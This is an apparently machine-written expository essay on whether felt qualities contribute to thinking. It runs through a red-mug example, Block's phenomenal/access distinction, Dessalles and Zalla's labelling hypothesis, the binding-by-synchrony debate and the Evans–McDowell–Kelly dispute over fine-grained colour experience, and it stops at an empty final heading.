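# Felt Qualities in Thinking: Non-Conceptual Detail, Hybrid Mental States and the Labelling Hypothesis

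## Felt qualities, concepts and the question between them

Experiences have felt qualities, such as the look of a particular red, the smell of coffee or the ache in a stubbed toe. Philosophers call these phenomenal qualities, or qualia (singular *quale*), meaning what an experience is like for the person who has it. People also think with concepts, which are much less detailed. Someone who sees a red mug can apply the concepts RED and MUG to it, but seems to see much more than those two words convey. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this extra detail contributes to thinking. Some think it helps people remember, judge and reason. Others think people do these things using only concepts and the brain's information processing, while felt qualities are lost early or accompany thinking without contributing to it.

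In *On the Evolution of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Jean-Louis Dessalles and Tiziana Zalla (1996) suggested that felt qualities work as labels on mental representations that let a creature tell them apart and judge how much each one matters. Judging this proposal requires a clear example and well-defined terms.

### A red mug

A woman sits at her kitchen table and looks at a red mug. An hour later, on the bus, she remembers the mug. Then she imagines another red mug that she would like to buy.

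At the table, her concepts let her think that there is a red mug in front of her. RED covers many shades, including those of ripe tomatoes and post boxes, so it does not distinguish this mug's red from similar reds. MUG lets her infer that the thing holds hot drinks and will probably break if dropped on a tiled floor. She can still use both concepts on the bus, with no mug in sight, and can recombine them to think of a blue mug, a red bus or a cupboard with no red mugs in it.

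Her experience at the table included other details. The red was one exact shade, slightly orange and darker under the rim. A stripe of glare ran down the left side, where the glaze caught the light from the window. The handle pointed at her right hand, and the mug stood at a definite distance from her, though she could not have given it in centimetres. A second mug, slightly pinker, matte and turned the other way, would fall under the same two concepts but look different.

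She could add concepts such as GLOSSY, ORANGE-RED and NEAR. Each would narrow the description, though how far she could get is disputed. Her thinking over the next hour matters more. On the bus she may wonder whether a scarf in a shop window matches the mug, whether the mug would fit on a narrow shelf, or whether she really saw it on the table or only meant to put it there. Her concepts might be all she needs for any of these questions, or she might need something of how the mug looked.

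### The vocabulary

According to Kind's *Qualia* (2026), Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the term *qualia* into philosophy in the late nineteenth century. C. I. Lewis and others later applied it to the properties of sense-data, which on their theory are private, picture-like items through which people perceive objects. That theory fell out of favour, and philosophers now mostly use the word without assuming any theory of perception. Saying that the woman's experience has a red quality therefore doesn't imply that there is a small red picture in her head.

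A concept is a reusable component of thought, such as RED or MUG, which a thinker can combine with others and apply when its object is absent. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003, revised 2024) treats them as abstract parts of what people think, and only the mastery of a concept as psychological. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), instead treats concepts as elements of the mental representations that people can use in reasoning, as Jacob Beck explains in a review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The difference matters little in the mug example, because on either view the woman's having RED shows in what she can do with it in thought.

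The content of a mental state is the way it represents the world as being, and hence how the world must be for the state to be accurate. Most philosophers accept that one may describe the content of a belief only in terms of concepts the believer has. Particle physics might correctly describe a mug and a table, for instance, but it would be a mistake to use it to report the woman's belief that her mug is on the table, because she does not think of them that way. Defenders of non-conceptual content say that this restriction does not hold for some other states, especially perceptual experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a state as having non-conceptual content if it can represent the world although its owner need not possess the concepts required to specify what it represents. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, gives the example of a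 creature that has no concept of a doughnut but whose experience represents a region of space as filled in a doughnut-like way.

Because that definition uses the words "need not", a potter who has a name for the exact glaze may see the mug just as non-conceptually as the woman does, provided that the potter's seeing does not depend on having the name. Philosophers also disagree about where the non-conceptual element lies. An experience and a belief might represent the same thing and differ only in that the belief requires concepts. Block holds roughly this view, and says that non-conceptual content is not a special kind of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans more towards the view that if the states differ in what they require, they will turn out to differ in content too.

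Being non-conceptual is not the same as being felt. Early stages of visual processing register features of the light for which the woman has no concepts, and she has no experience of those stages. Gareth Evans, who introduced the notion of non-conceptual content into analytic philosophy in 1982, held that perceptual information starts out unconscious and becomes conscious only when it feeds a system that thinks and applies concepts. In the other direction, some felt qualities may represent nothing. Block's favourite example is orgasm. Representationalists disagree with him, and in the strong form of their view, which Kind describes, what an experience is like is just a matter of what it represents. So the exact shade of the mug can figure in this subject both as information about a surface and as a look, and evidence about the information is not necessarily evidence about the look.

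A hybrid mental state is a single state that consists partly of concepts and partly of qualitative detail. If the woman's memory on the bus is hybrid, then RED, MUG and some detail of the mug's appearance all belong to the same memory. A thought accompanied by an unconnected image would not qualify. Block allows for hybrids of visual representations and concepts where seeing joins with judging. Dessalles and Zalla go much further and hold that we are always in hybrid states.

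### Phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness

Block's 1995 article draws the distinction on which the rest depends. Block argued that the word "consciousness" covers several notions, and that writers on the subject keep confusing two of them.

*Phenomenal consciousness* is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block did not think he could give a non-circular definition of the notion, so he pointed to it with examples such as seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting and being in pain.

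A state has *access consciousness* if being in it makes a representation of its content available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. These three conditions are jointly sufficient, but Block did not require the one about speech, because he wanted to include chimpanzees.

At the kitchen table the woman's state is conscious in both senses. The mug looks some way to her, and she can also infer that it will clash with the saucers, reach for it, and say that it is red. The two usually occur together, so Block described cases in which one occurs without the other. In one, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's description, the person was experiencing the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. For the reverse case he invented a patient with a blind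 region in the visual field who finds correct information about that region popping into his thoughts. The patient knows that there is an X there, but it does not look any way to him. Someone in the same condition with respect to the mug would know that a red mug stood on the left and could plan around it, but it would not look red to them. Block thought this case conceivable but said that he knew of no real one.

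This distinction cuts across the one between qualities and concepts. Block holds that thoughts can have an experiential side, and that one perceptual state can be conscious in both ways at once, phenomenally because of how it feels and accessibly because of what it represents.

The distinction matters for the mug because of an inference that Block attacked. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, though they guess well about simple stimuli there. Several writers had pointed out that such a patient, if thirsty, would not reach for a glass of water in the blind region, and had concluded that conscious experience has the function of making information available for reasoning and action. But the patient lacks access to the information as well as, apparently, any experience of the glass, and the missing access is enough to explain why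 the patient doesn't reach. The missing experience may cause the missing access. Block had no objection to that as a hypothesis, though he called it bold, but he complained that people had assumed it without noticing.

The same care applies on the bus. Suppose the woman picks out a scarf that exactly matches the mug. She had an experience of the shade, and she also had access to information about the shade, so her success does not by itself reveal whether the experience contributed anything. That depends on how the two kinds of consciousness connect, and Block sketched three possibilities:

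- **Gateway.** Specialised systems for colour, shape and the like feed phenomenal consciousness, which passes their results to an executive system in charge of reasoning and action. The mug's colour gets into the woman's reasoning by way of her experience of it. Block adapted this model from one by the psychologist Daniel Schacter.
- **Collapse.** A single system does both jobs. If experience just is some of the information processing, it has whatever function that processing has. If it is a by-product of the processing, it may have none.
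- **Epiphenomenal.** The executive system and phenomenal consciousness change places, so that the executive has what it needs without any help from experience. The mug still looks red to her, but the look makes no difference to what she does.

Not everyone accepted that feeling and access are two separate things. Jennifer Church (1995), in *Fallacies or analyses?*, suggested that calling a property phenomenal may just mean that people have access to it in a special way. If Church is right, a feeling cannot remain once all access to it is removed. Atkinson and Davies (1995), in *Consciousness without conflation*, agreed with Block that theories of information processing cannot fully explain experience, but found less confusion among psychologists than he did. They thought that an everyday understanding of how experience relates to access made some of the reasoning he criticised plausible.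 Block has kept the distinction. In the preface to the 2023 book he traces it to a difference between perception, conscious or not, and the access that thinking has to perception. This is close to the difference between the woman's seeing the mug and her later thoughts about it.

### Three questions

"Do felt qualities play a part in thinking?" sounds like one question. It contains at least three:

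1. Does experience contain detail that concepts leave out?
2. Do later thought processes use that detail?
3. If they do, does it matter that the person experiences the detail, or would the same information do the same work unfelt?

Whether experience contains more detail than concepts capture is a question about what the woman at the table experiences while she is looking. Even a firm yes would leave open what happens after she gets up. She might see the exact shade but keep only the concept RED by the time she reaches the door. Dessalles and Zalla consider, but ultimately reject, a mental architecture of this kind, in which fine detail serves the early stages of recognition and then disappears as more abstract features take over.

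Whether later thinking uses the detail is a causal question that one could in principle test. One could keep RED and MUG fixed, change the shade or the gloss, and see whether this affects what the woman later remembers, how sure she is, or what she concludes. But what counts as "use" is not straightforward. Block notes that some philosophers would allow only fully conceptualised content to figure in reasoning, in which case non-conceptual detail could never be access-conscious. Adapting a suggestion by Martin Davies and Glyn Humphreys, he also mentions the option of counting content as accessible if it would be available for reasoning were the person to have the relevant concepts. Detail could also influence thinking without serving as a premise. The clarity of the remembered mug might make the woman more confident that she saw it, even if she never thinks "this memory is clear, so it is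 probably genuine". If felt qualities act as labels, they could well do so in this less deliberate way.

Philosophers disagree about how much of thinking relies on perceptual material. Block holds that perception is iconic by nature, meaning roughly that it represents as pictures or thermometers do, with degrees of difference in the representation matching degrees of difference in the thing represented. He holds that thinking is not iconic by nature, although it can incorporate images. In *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024), Christopher Hill argues against Block that large parts of cognition involve or depend on iconic representations. Neither position settles whether a person must feel these representations.

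To ask whether the feeling matters, we have to hold the information constant and vary the experience, at least in imagination. Philosophers do this with zombies. A zombie, in Kind's account of the argument, is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that has no qualia but still winces and says "ouch" when it stubs its toe. The woman's zombie twin would choose the same scarf. Philosophers dispute whether such a creature is possible and what would follow if it were. Block compares phenomenal consciousness to the water in a hydraulic computer. An electrical machine might carry out the same computations without water, but it would be wrong to conclude that the water in the hydraulic machine does nothing. Similarly, even if something unfelt could produce the same choice, the feeling might be what produces it in the woman. Dessalles and Zalla recognise that labelling leaves this question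 open, because natural selection might have favoured certain neural processes for labelling representations well, and felt qualities might simply accompany those processes.

Some philosophers think that concepts are enough. John McDowell argues that experience contains nothing beyond them, because he allows concepts such as THAT SHADE. Others think that any extra detail is lost before thinking starts. Dessalles and Zalla, among others, think that later thought uses the detail, so how the mug looked still affects what the woman remembers and concludes on the bus. Epiphenomenalists can agree that the information in the detail affects her thinking, but they hold that the feeling itself has no effect.

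## The labelling hypothesis and what it would require

In a paper dated October 1996 and published in 1998, Dessalles and Zalla proposed that felt qualities serve as labels. They came to this view of thinking by asking an evolutionary question: why should any processing come with experience when so much complicated processing manages without it? Most of what happens in a body is unfelt. People do not feel their immune systems working or notice the small corrections that keep them upright, and nobody can observe themselves turning a stream of sound into words.

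### Separate senses and separate situations

The argument begins with where felt qualities appear. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Dessalles and Zalla divide perception among modules, specialised systems that each handle one kind of input with little influence from the rest of the mind. A person has no access to a module's workings and experiences only its output. The woman at the kitchen table sees the edges of the mug but does not experience the steps by which her visual system finds them.

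They support this by noting that brain damage can remove one sort of experience and spare the others. Damage to the visual cortex, for example, can remove sight alone. Such selective losses would be hard to explain if experience came from the complexity of the brain as a whole.

Qualities also stay distinct from one another, and nobody confuses the redness of an apple with its taste. Qualities are involuntary too, since a person looking at a red screen can't choose not to see red. Both features would suit a label, which is of little use if it can be confused with other labels or if someone has to remember to attach it.

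Qualities are less cleanly separable than the apple example suggests. One of the paper's examples of a quality is the taste of red wine, but much of what drinkers call the taste of wine comes from smell, so two senses can evidently combine into something that people find hard to separate. A few such cases would not weaken the argument much, because a label needs many separate parts but does not need every pair of qualities to be separable.

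The other premise concerns learning. A frog treats any small flying thing as food, and this serves it well enough. But if all flies look the same to the frog, it cannot learn about particular kinds of fly. A creature that could mark each encounter as distinct, and got simple feedback about whether the thing was edible, could learn a great deal about food.

Dessalles and Zalla infer from these premises that qualities serve as the marks. But qualities could be suited to this role without having it. Modules that do different work would produce distinct outputs even if nothing later used those outputs as labels. To fill this gap, Dessalles and Zalla cite research on source monitoring, which suggests that people judge where a memory came from partly by how much perceptual detail it has.

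### Two kinds of label

Labels have two functions in the labelling hypothesis. A perceptual label singles out one situation from all others, and a value label marks a situation as good or bad on some scale, such as how edible, dangerous or attractive it is. Perceptual labels require many possible combinations, which people have because they experience colour, shape, temperature, weight, sound and distance all at once. Value labels require a wide range of intensity, so that a creature can compare one situation with another. Pain, for example, runs from a twinge to agony, and joy, pride and nostalgia also vary in intensity.

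Some arithmetic shows how far apart these demands are. Take five qualities of the mug as the woman sees it: its hue, its lightness, its gloss, the angle of its handle and its distance from her. Suppose that she can distinguish ten levels of each, and that each can vary without the others. The number of possible labels is then

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000.

A single pain scale with ten levels gives ten labels. Suppose a person remembers forty scenes and each is given a label at random, with every label equally likely. If there are only ten labels, about four scenes will share each one. With 100,000 labels, the probability that at least one of the 780 pairs of scenes shares a label is about 0.8 per cent.

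The figure of 100,000 is the maximum for this example. If glossier mugs always looked lighter, so that gloss determined lightness, only 10,000 labels would remain.

The pain scale has an order that the combination lacks. A pain of eight is worse than a pain of three, so a creature with two painful memories can tell which situation to avoid first. There is no similar way to rank a redder, more distant mug against a pinker, nearer one.

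Suppose the woman once burnt her fingers on the red mug. The pain gives that memory a high value, and when she next reaches for hot tea, it should count for more than a memory of the mug feeling pleasantly warm. She cannot tell from the pain which mug burnt her, but she can from the perceptual label, because the pinker, matte mug has a different hue, gloss and handle angle. She can also tell from the labels how similar two mugs are. If they differ by one step in hue and match on the other four features, what she has learnt about one can guide her with the other. Serial numbers would not show this similarity, because mugs numbered 40,817 and 62,395 might be nearly identical or completely different.

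Two of the five qualities, handle angle and distance, depend more on the moment than on the mug, and they change as soon as she gets up. The full label therefore picks out the mug as she saw it at breakfast, and to recognise the same mug tomorrow she would have to ignore part of the label. This fits the authors' claim that perceptual labels individualise contexts. It would also suit her question on the bus about whether she really saw the mug on the table.

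In a short companion piece, *Phenomenal Consciousness as Phenotype*, Dessalles and Zalla (1998) added that the qualities of each sense have their own structure, which could help to identify where information came from. Colours resemble and differ from one another in different ways than pitches do, so anything with a place among the colours belongs to vision. This would not tell the woman whether she saw the mug or imagined it, since an imagined mug has a colour too. For that distinction, Dessalles and Zalla rely on the amount of detail.

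The same trait may not supply both value labels and perceptual labels. In his theory of consciousness, Gerald Edelman assigned evaluation to evolutionarily older parts of the brain than categorisation. In an essay on evolutionary explanations of consciousness, Irina Mikhalevich discusses accounts that focus on valence, the goodness or badness of a mental state, rather than phenomenal consciousness. Mikhalevich also counts how to divide organisms into traits among the field's unresolved problems. A creature might rank situations by pain and pleasure while having few other felt qualities. Evidence that pain guides choices would then support the hypothesis for value labels but not for perceptual ones.

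### Why not a header?

Computers label things more simply. An email has a header, and a file contains information that identifies it as text or a picture. The content passes through unchanged with the label attached. Dessalles and Zalla argue that evolution could not have used this method, because the brain never merely passes information on.

Their example is an image, which reaches the retina as something like a grid of pixels with no boundaries marked on it. An edge detector takes in pixels and indicates whether there is an edge with a certain orientation at a certain place. The next stage takes in only edges. Marking up a text on a computer adds a few characters and leaves the text in place. But each neural stage replaces one set of symbols with another, so a header written in the old symbols would disappear with them. They accept that one could build almost anything out of neurons, even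 a device for computing square roots, but their claim is about biologically plausible circuits.

This argument rules out less than it seems to, because a label could take a separate route from the message, or a later stage could send it back. The neuroscientist Pieter Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, describes an artificial neural network that sends labels back. It analyses a photograph up to the level of categories such as people and bicycles, then runs a feedback pass that marks which pixels belong to which category. The first pass turns pixels into something else, as neural processing must according to this argument, but the feedback pass can still label them.

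The argument also threatens the authors' proposal. If every stage replaces its input, then the exact red of the mug, which appears at the output of the colour system, should be lost for the same reason as headers when a later stage replaces that output with the concepts RED and MUG. The proposal therefore needs some way for qualities to survive, which the authors take from Christoph von der Malsburg, a theorist of neural networks.

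### Symbols that keep their details

In a 1986 paper, von der Malsburg contrasted symbols used for communication with symbols used for thinking. The written word *mug* contains none of a mug's details, such as its handle. It works by evoking something richer in the reader's mind, and von der Malsburg held that this richer thing must contain the details itself, or the word would have nothing to evoke.

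He was arguing against a strict hierarchy, in which details drop out as processing goes on and a dedicated unit at the top stands for the whole object. A brain would run out of such units. In the mug example, it would need 100,000 to cover every combination, whereas 50 would be enough if each stood for one level of one quality. Dedicated units also have no parts in common, so if one stood for the red mug and another for the pink mug, nothing learnt about the first would carry over to the second. With the 50 units, two similar mugs activate many of the same ones, so what the woman learns about one mug can affect her response to the other.

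The same reasoning extends to abstract thought, as von der Malsburg argued in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism and the Brain* (2023). "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" share a structure, but to recognise it, a mind must register that John and Bill are people and that loving and hating are relations between people. The bare tokens do not contain this information, so each symbol must come with a rich set of micro-features, a term von der Malsburg borrows from his opponents.

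His account of how the brain does this also offers a way around the header problem, because the details mostly stay in lower areas of the cortex, where neurons represent colour, texture and motion finely. Higher areas contain general patterns called schemata. The connections between areas are too sparse to carry much content, and only help to select which pattern in one area goes with which pattern in another. When the woman judges that the thing in front of her is a mug, the representation of the exact red stays active in the lower area, connected to the mug schema, and does not have to reach the area that deals with mugs.

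The neurons in such a pattern keep one another active, and each needs input from perhaps a few dozen others. Random wiring would not provide enough input. If a neuron has 10,000 incoming connections, and one neuron in 10,000 is active at any time, it receives input from only one active neuron on average. Learning therefore has to build groups of mutually supporting neurons, which von der Malsburg calls net fragments. In *Concerning the Neural Code* (2018) he proposed that memory consists of these fragments and that every active state of the brain switches some of them on. If so, remembering the mug later, while on the bus, could reactivate some of the fragments that were active at breakfast.

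If mental symbols keep their details, the qualities that appear at the output of the senses remain available when people form and revise beliefs. Those processes need to take account of where a representation came from, and its details provide a clue. But qualities can label a concept only if both belong to the same representation, so Dessalles and Zalla conclude that we are always in hybrid states.

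One weakness of this step is that von der Malsburg's details need not be felt. For example, being a person is a micro-feature of John, but it has no obvious look or smell. Von der Malsburg argued for symbols that are rich in information. The paper treats some of that richness as experience because it has already placed experience at the output of the senses.

The claim that we are always in hybrid states raises a different problem. The authors also write that people who recall information without its qualities experience it as mere knowledge or belief. The woman might know in this way that her sister owns a red mug, because someone told her. If that counts as a mental state with no qualities, then we are not always in hybrid states. Perhaps the authors mean only that some quality is present whenever a person thinks. That is much easier to accept, but an unrelated quality, such as the hum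 of a fridge, does not label a thought about a mug. The labelling hypothesis only needs many thoughts to be hybrid, and it can even make use of the exceptions, since a lack of detail might itself mark something as hearsay.

### Keeping the qualities together

A label made of five qualities works only if the five stay linked to the same object. Suppose the red mug and the pinker one stand side by side and differ in all five qualities. Ten of the 50 units are then active, two for each quality, but they don't show which hue goes with which gloss. The two values of each quality can be assigned to the mugs in two ways, so the same ten units fit 2⁵ ÷ 2 = 16 different pairs of mugs.

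Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, and people sometimes get the binding wrong. In an experiment that Roelfsema describes, Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed people digits with coloured letters between them. The main task was to report the digits, but when people were also asked about the letters, they sometimes reported a brown T when they had seen a blue T and a brown R.

Dessalles and Zalla adopted a solution that von der Malsburg had proposed in 1981. On his proposal, a neuron's firing rate indicates how well the stimulus matches the feature it responds to, while the timing of its spikes indicates which object the feature belongs to. The neurons for the red mug's hue, gloss and handle would fire within a few milliseconds of one another, and those for the pink mug would fire together at other moments. These groupings are temporary, so a neuron can help represent the red mug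 now and a red bus later. This provides the enormous number of combinations that perceptual labels need. Dessalles and Zalla also suggested that natural selection favoured phenomenal consciousness as a way of labelling through binding.

The idea had experimental support. Wolf Singer's group recorded from neurons about seven millimetres apart in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. The neurons fired most synchronously when one long bar stimulated both, less so when two separate but similar bars did, and least when the two bars moved in opposite directions.

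The theory also had critics from early on. *A solution to the binding problem?* (1996), published the month before the date on the labelling paper, reported that new results and theoretical insights cast doubt on the role of synchrony. In *Synchrony Unbound*, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) called the theory untenable.

Some of their objections were about logic. Synchrony might signal that certain features belong together, but the brain would have to determine which contours belonged to which mug before it could synchronise the right neurons. Something would also have to read the signal, and a neuron that responded only when a particular group of inputs arrived together would just be a dedicated unit again.

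Other objections were about numbers. Shadlen and Movshon estimated that a cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it sends, so many will coincide by chance within any window of 5 to 10 milliseconds. The rhythm that Singer's group had found repeats about 40 times a second, so each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. At a precision of 5 to 10 milliseconds, a cycle has room for two to five separate groups, far fewer than the virtually infinite combinations that the labelling paper describes. This limits how many objects the brain could keep apart at once, but not how many different combinations could occur over time. Shadlen and Movshon also pointed out that the striking result with the long bar rested on two reported cases. When animals made perceptual judgements, changes in what they perceived went with changes in firing rate, not synchrony.

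Later tests have mostly supported the critics. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) describes recordings from area MT, part of the visual cortex, in which synchrony depended little on whether features of a scene with partly hidden objects belonged to the same object. Roelfsema, who had worked with Singer on synchrony in the 1990s, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that synchrony has nothing to do with binding. In one experiment, monkeys mentally traced one curve and ignored another. Neurons responding to the same curve were no more synchronised than those responding to different curves, and in one of the monkeys they did not synchronise at all. Fast synchrony also fades over a few millimetres of cortex, while a large object can activate neurons centimetres apart. Histed and Maunsell used light to trigger spikes in the visual cortex of mice. The mice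 detected spikes packed into a few milliseconds no better than the same number spread over 100 milliseconds.

Synchrony still has defenders. In *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, Gansel treats millisecond-scale synchrony as functionally important. A 2023 Medical Xpress article about Roelfsema's review includes the complaint that many scientists still believe the theory.

Roelfsema proposes that the brain binds features by raising firing rates rather than by synchrony. When the woman attends to the red mug, neurons that respond to its hue, gloss and outline fire faster than those that respond to the pink mug. The increase comes after a first wave of activity and spreads from one part of the object to the next. When researchers silenced the visual cortex of mice just after that first wave, the mice could still detect a striped pattern on a plain grey background but could not pick out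 a figure from a textured background.

The labelling hypothesis can do without synchrony, because it needs the qualities of a thing to stay together and how they do so matters little. Von der Malsburg himself now explains binding by the way neurons in a net connect with and support one another. But if binding depends on firing rates, as in Roelfsema's account, people can bind new combinations of features for only one object at a time, although the brain has dedicated neurons for some common combinations, such as red and vertical. The woman could not then hold complete labels for the mug and the scarf at the same time. She would have to attend to one and then the other, so her comparison would depend on how well the first label lasted.

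The suggested link between binding and consciousness gives the labelling hypothesis less support. Roelfsema relates raised firing to workspace theories, on which a perceived object reaches awareness when the brain amplifies its representation and broadcasts it widely. Broadcasting sounds like what Block calls access consciousness, so such an account may explain how the mug's details become available without giving the feeling any role. Nearly all of these experiments also tested animals or people while the objects were in view, whereas a label that helps someone on the bus think about the mug has to work when the mug is absent.

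### Five requirements

The labelling hypothesis combines the five claims below. All of them would have to be true for felt qualities to work as labels, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

1. The qualities are distinct and combinable. Labels have to differ from one another, and without combinations there would be too few of them. It would count against this if people often could not tell which of two qualities had changed, or if two qualities together never helped them to tell things apart better than the more useful one alone.

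2. The qualities persist to the stage where people apply concepts. They might remain active in lower areas, as von der Malsburg suggests, or come back when a person remembers. The requirement would fail if people who could easily distinguish two reds side by side did no better from memory, even a moment later, than the concept RED would allow.

3. Some process reads them. It is not enough for the detail to be there. Suppose that people could describe the detail of a memory when someone asked, but that their judgements about its origin, importance or likeness to other things came out the same however much detail it had. The detail would then be present without being a label.

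4. They change the outcome beyond what the concept does. The test is to vary the detail while the concepts stay the same. It would count against the hypothesis if the effect disappeared once researchers allowed for finer concepts that people might have used, such as ORANGE-RED or GLOSSY.

5. The effect depends on the person's experiencing the qualities, and not only on the sensory information. The result to look for here is a person who has the same information, equally available for reasoning and action, but no experience of it, and who remembers and judges just as well as everyone else.

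Dessalles and Zalla argue for the fifth requirement much less directly than for the others. For the first four, they draw on the effects of brain damage, von der Malsburg's case against strict hierarchies and research into memory. They say they have "no direct evidence" that natural selection favoured consciousness itself for labelling, and rely instead on an evolutionary argument based on how well the felt differences among vowels and colours suit the task of telling them apart.

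The fifth requirement is the hardest to test. People who lack an experience usually lack access to the information too, like Block's thirsty patient, so worse performance would be weak evidence. Equal performance would be more informative, since it would show that the information can have the same effect without being felt. Even then, by Block's point about the hydraulic computer, feeling might still produce that effect in people who have it.

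## Arguments that experience holds more detail than concepts

Felt qualities can label thoughts only if they contain detail that the thinker's concepts leave out. Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that experience contains such detail, and most of the dispute since has been about shades of colour.

### Two paint chips

Suppose the woman decides to paint a wall to match her mug, and a shop gives her two paint chips in very similar reds. When she holds them side by side, she can reliably see that they differ, but she has no separate concept for either shade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two such shades red27 and red29. A colour expert might think of them that way, but she thinks of both chips as just red, or at most orange-red.

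Evans asked whether it makes sense to suppose that people have as many colour concepts as shades they can discriminate, and he plainly thought that they do not. Applied to the chips, his argument from fineness of grain has these steps:

1. The woman can tell more shades apart by sight than she has concepts for.
2. If she can tell two shades apart by sight, her experience represents them differently.
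3. If the content of her experience consisted entirely of concepts she has, it could represent two shades differently only if she had a different concept for each.
4. So the content of her experience does not consist entirely of concepts she has.

The argument also works for shapes, textures and sounds. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, gives the example of someone without absolute pitch, who cannot identify a note but can tell it from many others by how it sounds. Peacocke adds that both sides accept that experience is this detailed. They disagree about whether the detail is conceptual.

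Conceptualists reject this conclusion. The best known of them, John McDowell, did so because of a view about how experience justifies belief. The woman believes that the left-hand chip is darker because it looks darker. McDowell held that the look can be her reason for the belief, and not just its cause, only if the look already has conceptual content. He therefore had to hold that even her experience of the exact shade is conceptual.

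### "That shade"

McDowell denied that the woman sees more shades than she has concepts for. Evans had counted only general concepts such as RED, but the woman can also look at the left-hand chip and think THAT SHADE. This is a demonstrative concept, which picks out its object through the thinker's perception of it. As Ablondi explains in *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content*, McDowell thought that people form each of these concepts when they need it, using the chip itself as a sample, rather than keeping a stock of them, so their concepts are always as fine-grained as their experience.

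McDowell did not think that pointing was enough. He compared it to Wittgenstein's example of a man who says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on his head to prove it. For THAT SHADE to count as a concept, McDowell required that the woman still be able to recognise the shade for at least a moment after she stops looking at the chip.

In *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001), the philosopher Sean Kelly used this requirement, which he called the re-identification condition, against McDowell. Under this condition, a person has a demonstrative concept of something only if they can recognise it consistently when it appears again. They may make some mistakes, and the interval can be very short, but random answers are not enough. Kelly supported the condition by imagining a man who can always tell a triangle from a square when he sees them together. When someone then shows him the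 triangle ten times and asks whether it is the shape that was on his left, he says yes five times and no five times. Kelly thought nobody would credit this man with a concept of that shape.

The woman could fail with the paint chips in the same way. She sees both chips together and says correctly that they differ. The shop assistant then puts them away, brings out the left-hand one ten times, and asks each time whether it is the one that was on the left. She says yes five times and no five times. Her experience distinguished the two shades, but by the re-identification condition she has no demonstrative concept of the left-hand one. Kelly thought such failures were common in ordinary life, as when someone picks the better of two chips, drops them, and cannot tell which one she had picked.

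To make this a practical test, the assistant should show the right-hand chip on some trials, because otherwise a person who said yes every time would score ten out of ten without remembering anything. Even then, ten trials are not many, because someone guessing at random would get eight or more right about 5 per cent of the time.

McDowell held that experience *must* be conceptual, so one conceivable exception would refute him. Kelly's argument therefore does not depend on how often people fail to recognise a shade they saw earlier, which is a matter for experiments. However short a time McDowell required people to remember a shade, we can imagine someone who forgets it sooner, and nothing about seeing seems to rule such a person out. Peacocke added that nobody can recognise a shade on first seeing it, yet it looks exactly as specific then as it does later.

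Speaks (2009), in *Nonconceptual content*, replied that Kelly's case refutes the re-identification condition but not McDowell's view. The woman can look at the single chip and say, "I'm not sure whether that colour is the one I saw on the left." She understands her own sentence, so she must be able to think about that colour. She also has to understand the assistant's question, which is about the same colour. Speaks seems to be right, because it would be very odd to say that someone staring at a colour and wondering about it cannot have a thought about it.

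But this reply applies to demonstrative concepts only while the chip is in view. If the woman can lose such a concept as soon as she looks away, she may have no concept of the mug's exact shade when she is on the bus.

Kelly's case is also a problem for the labelling hypothesis, which requires memory for colour to be more detailed than the concept RED, though less detailed than sight. If people could not recognise a shade a minute after seeing it, this would suggest that experience contains more detail than their lasting concepts, but also that they had lost the extra detail by then.

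### Too fine, too coarse

In *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?*, Kelly sets out and disputes a different objection to demonstrative concepts, which Peacocke made in 1998. Someone looking at a scarf can think of its colour using three different concepts, THAT SHADE, THAT RED or THAT SCARLET, and Peacocke found it implausible that just one of them belongs to the experience. Suppose one person has the concept SCARLET and another has only RED. Peacocke's intuition was that the scarf looks the same to both, although the most specific demonstrative concepts available to them differ.

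Kelly suggested two replies that McDowell could make. The first is that the scarf does look different to the two people, much as an interior decorator might see colours differently from everyone else. The second is that both experiences contain the concept THAT SHADE. Peacocke had tried to block the second reply by supposing that neither person has the general concept SHADE. Kelly thought this unfair, because anyone who has the concept RED must know that it refers to a feature of the object, namely its colour or shade.

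Peacocke's 2001 paper gives a better example. Someone hears a clarinet and thinks "That's beautiful", meaning its timbre, and only later acquires the concept TIMBRE. The thought is about the timbre rather than the pitch or loudness because of how the person hears the sound. If so, the hearing helps explain what the demonstrative concept refers to, so the concept cannot explain the hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general version of this argument, in which a person must see a colour before they can refer to it in thought with a demonstrative. The conceptualist Bill Brewer replied that neither comes first, because seeing the colour *is* having an experience with THAT SHADE in its content.

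Kelly thought that demonstrative concepts were too coarse to capture how colours look. A white office wall looks white all over, but the sunlit part looks different from the part in shadow. Since the paint is the same colour in both places, the concept THAT COLOUR picks out the same colour in each and does not capture the difference in how they look. Kelly also drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty's remark that the blue of a carpet would not be the same blue if it were not a woolly blue.

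Conceptualists can answer both examples by allowing more concepts. Peacocke, who was not a conceptualist, pointed out that concepts of lighting could capture the difference between the two parts of the wall. Ablondi suggested that someone looking at a scarlet scarf might form a new concept, something like WOOLLY SCARLET. Ablondi also doubted that colours depend so closely on their objects, because a child then couldn't see that a fire engine and a crayon are the same red.

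A third paint chip raises a different problem. Suppose the woman cannot tell chip A from chip B, or B from C, but can tell A from C. McDowell suggested that something has "that shade" if nobody can tell its colour from that of the sample. By this rule, a concept formed from chip B covers both A and C. She can see that A and C differ, so the concept is coarser than her experience.

### Conceptualism without an exact match

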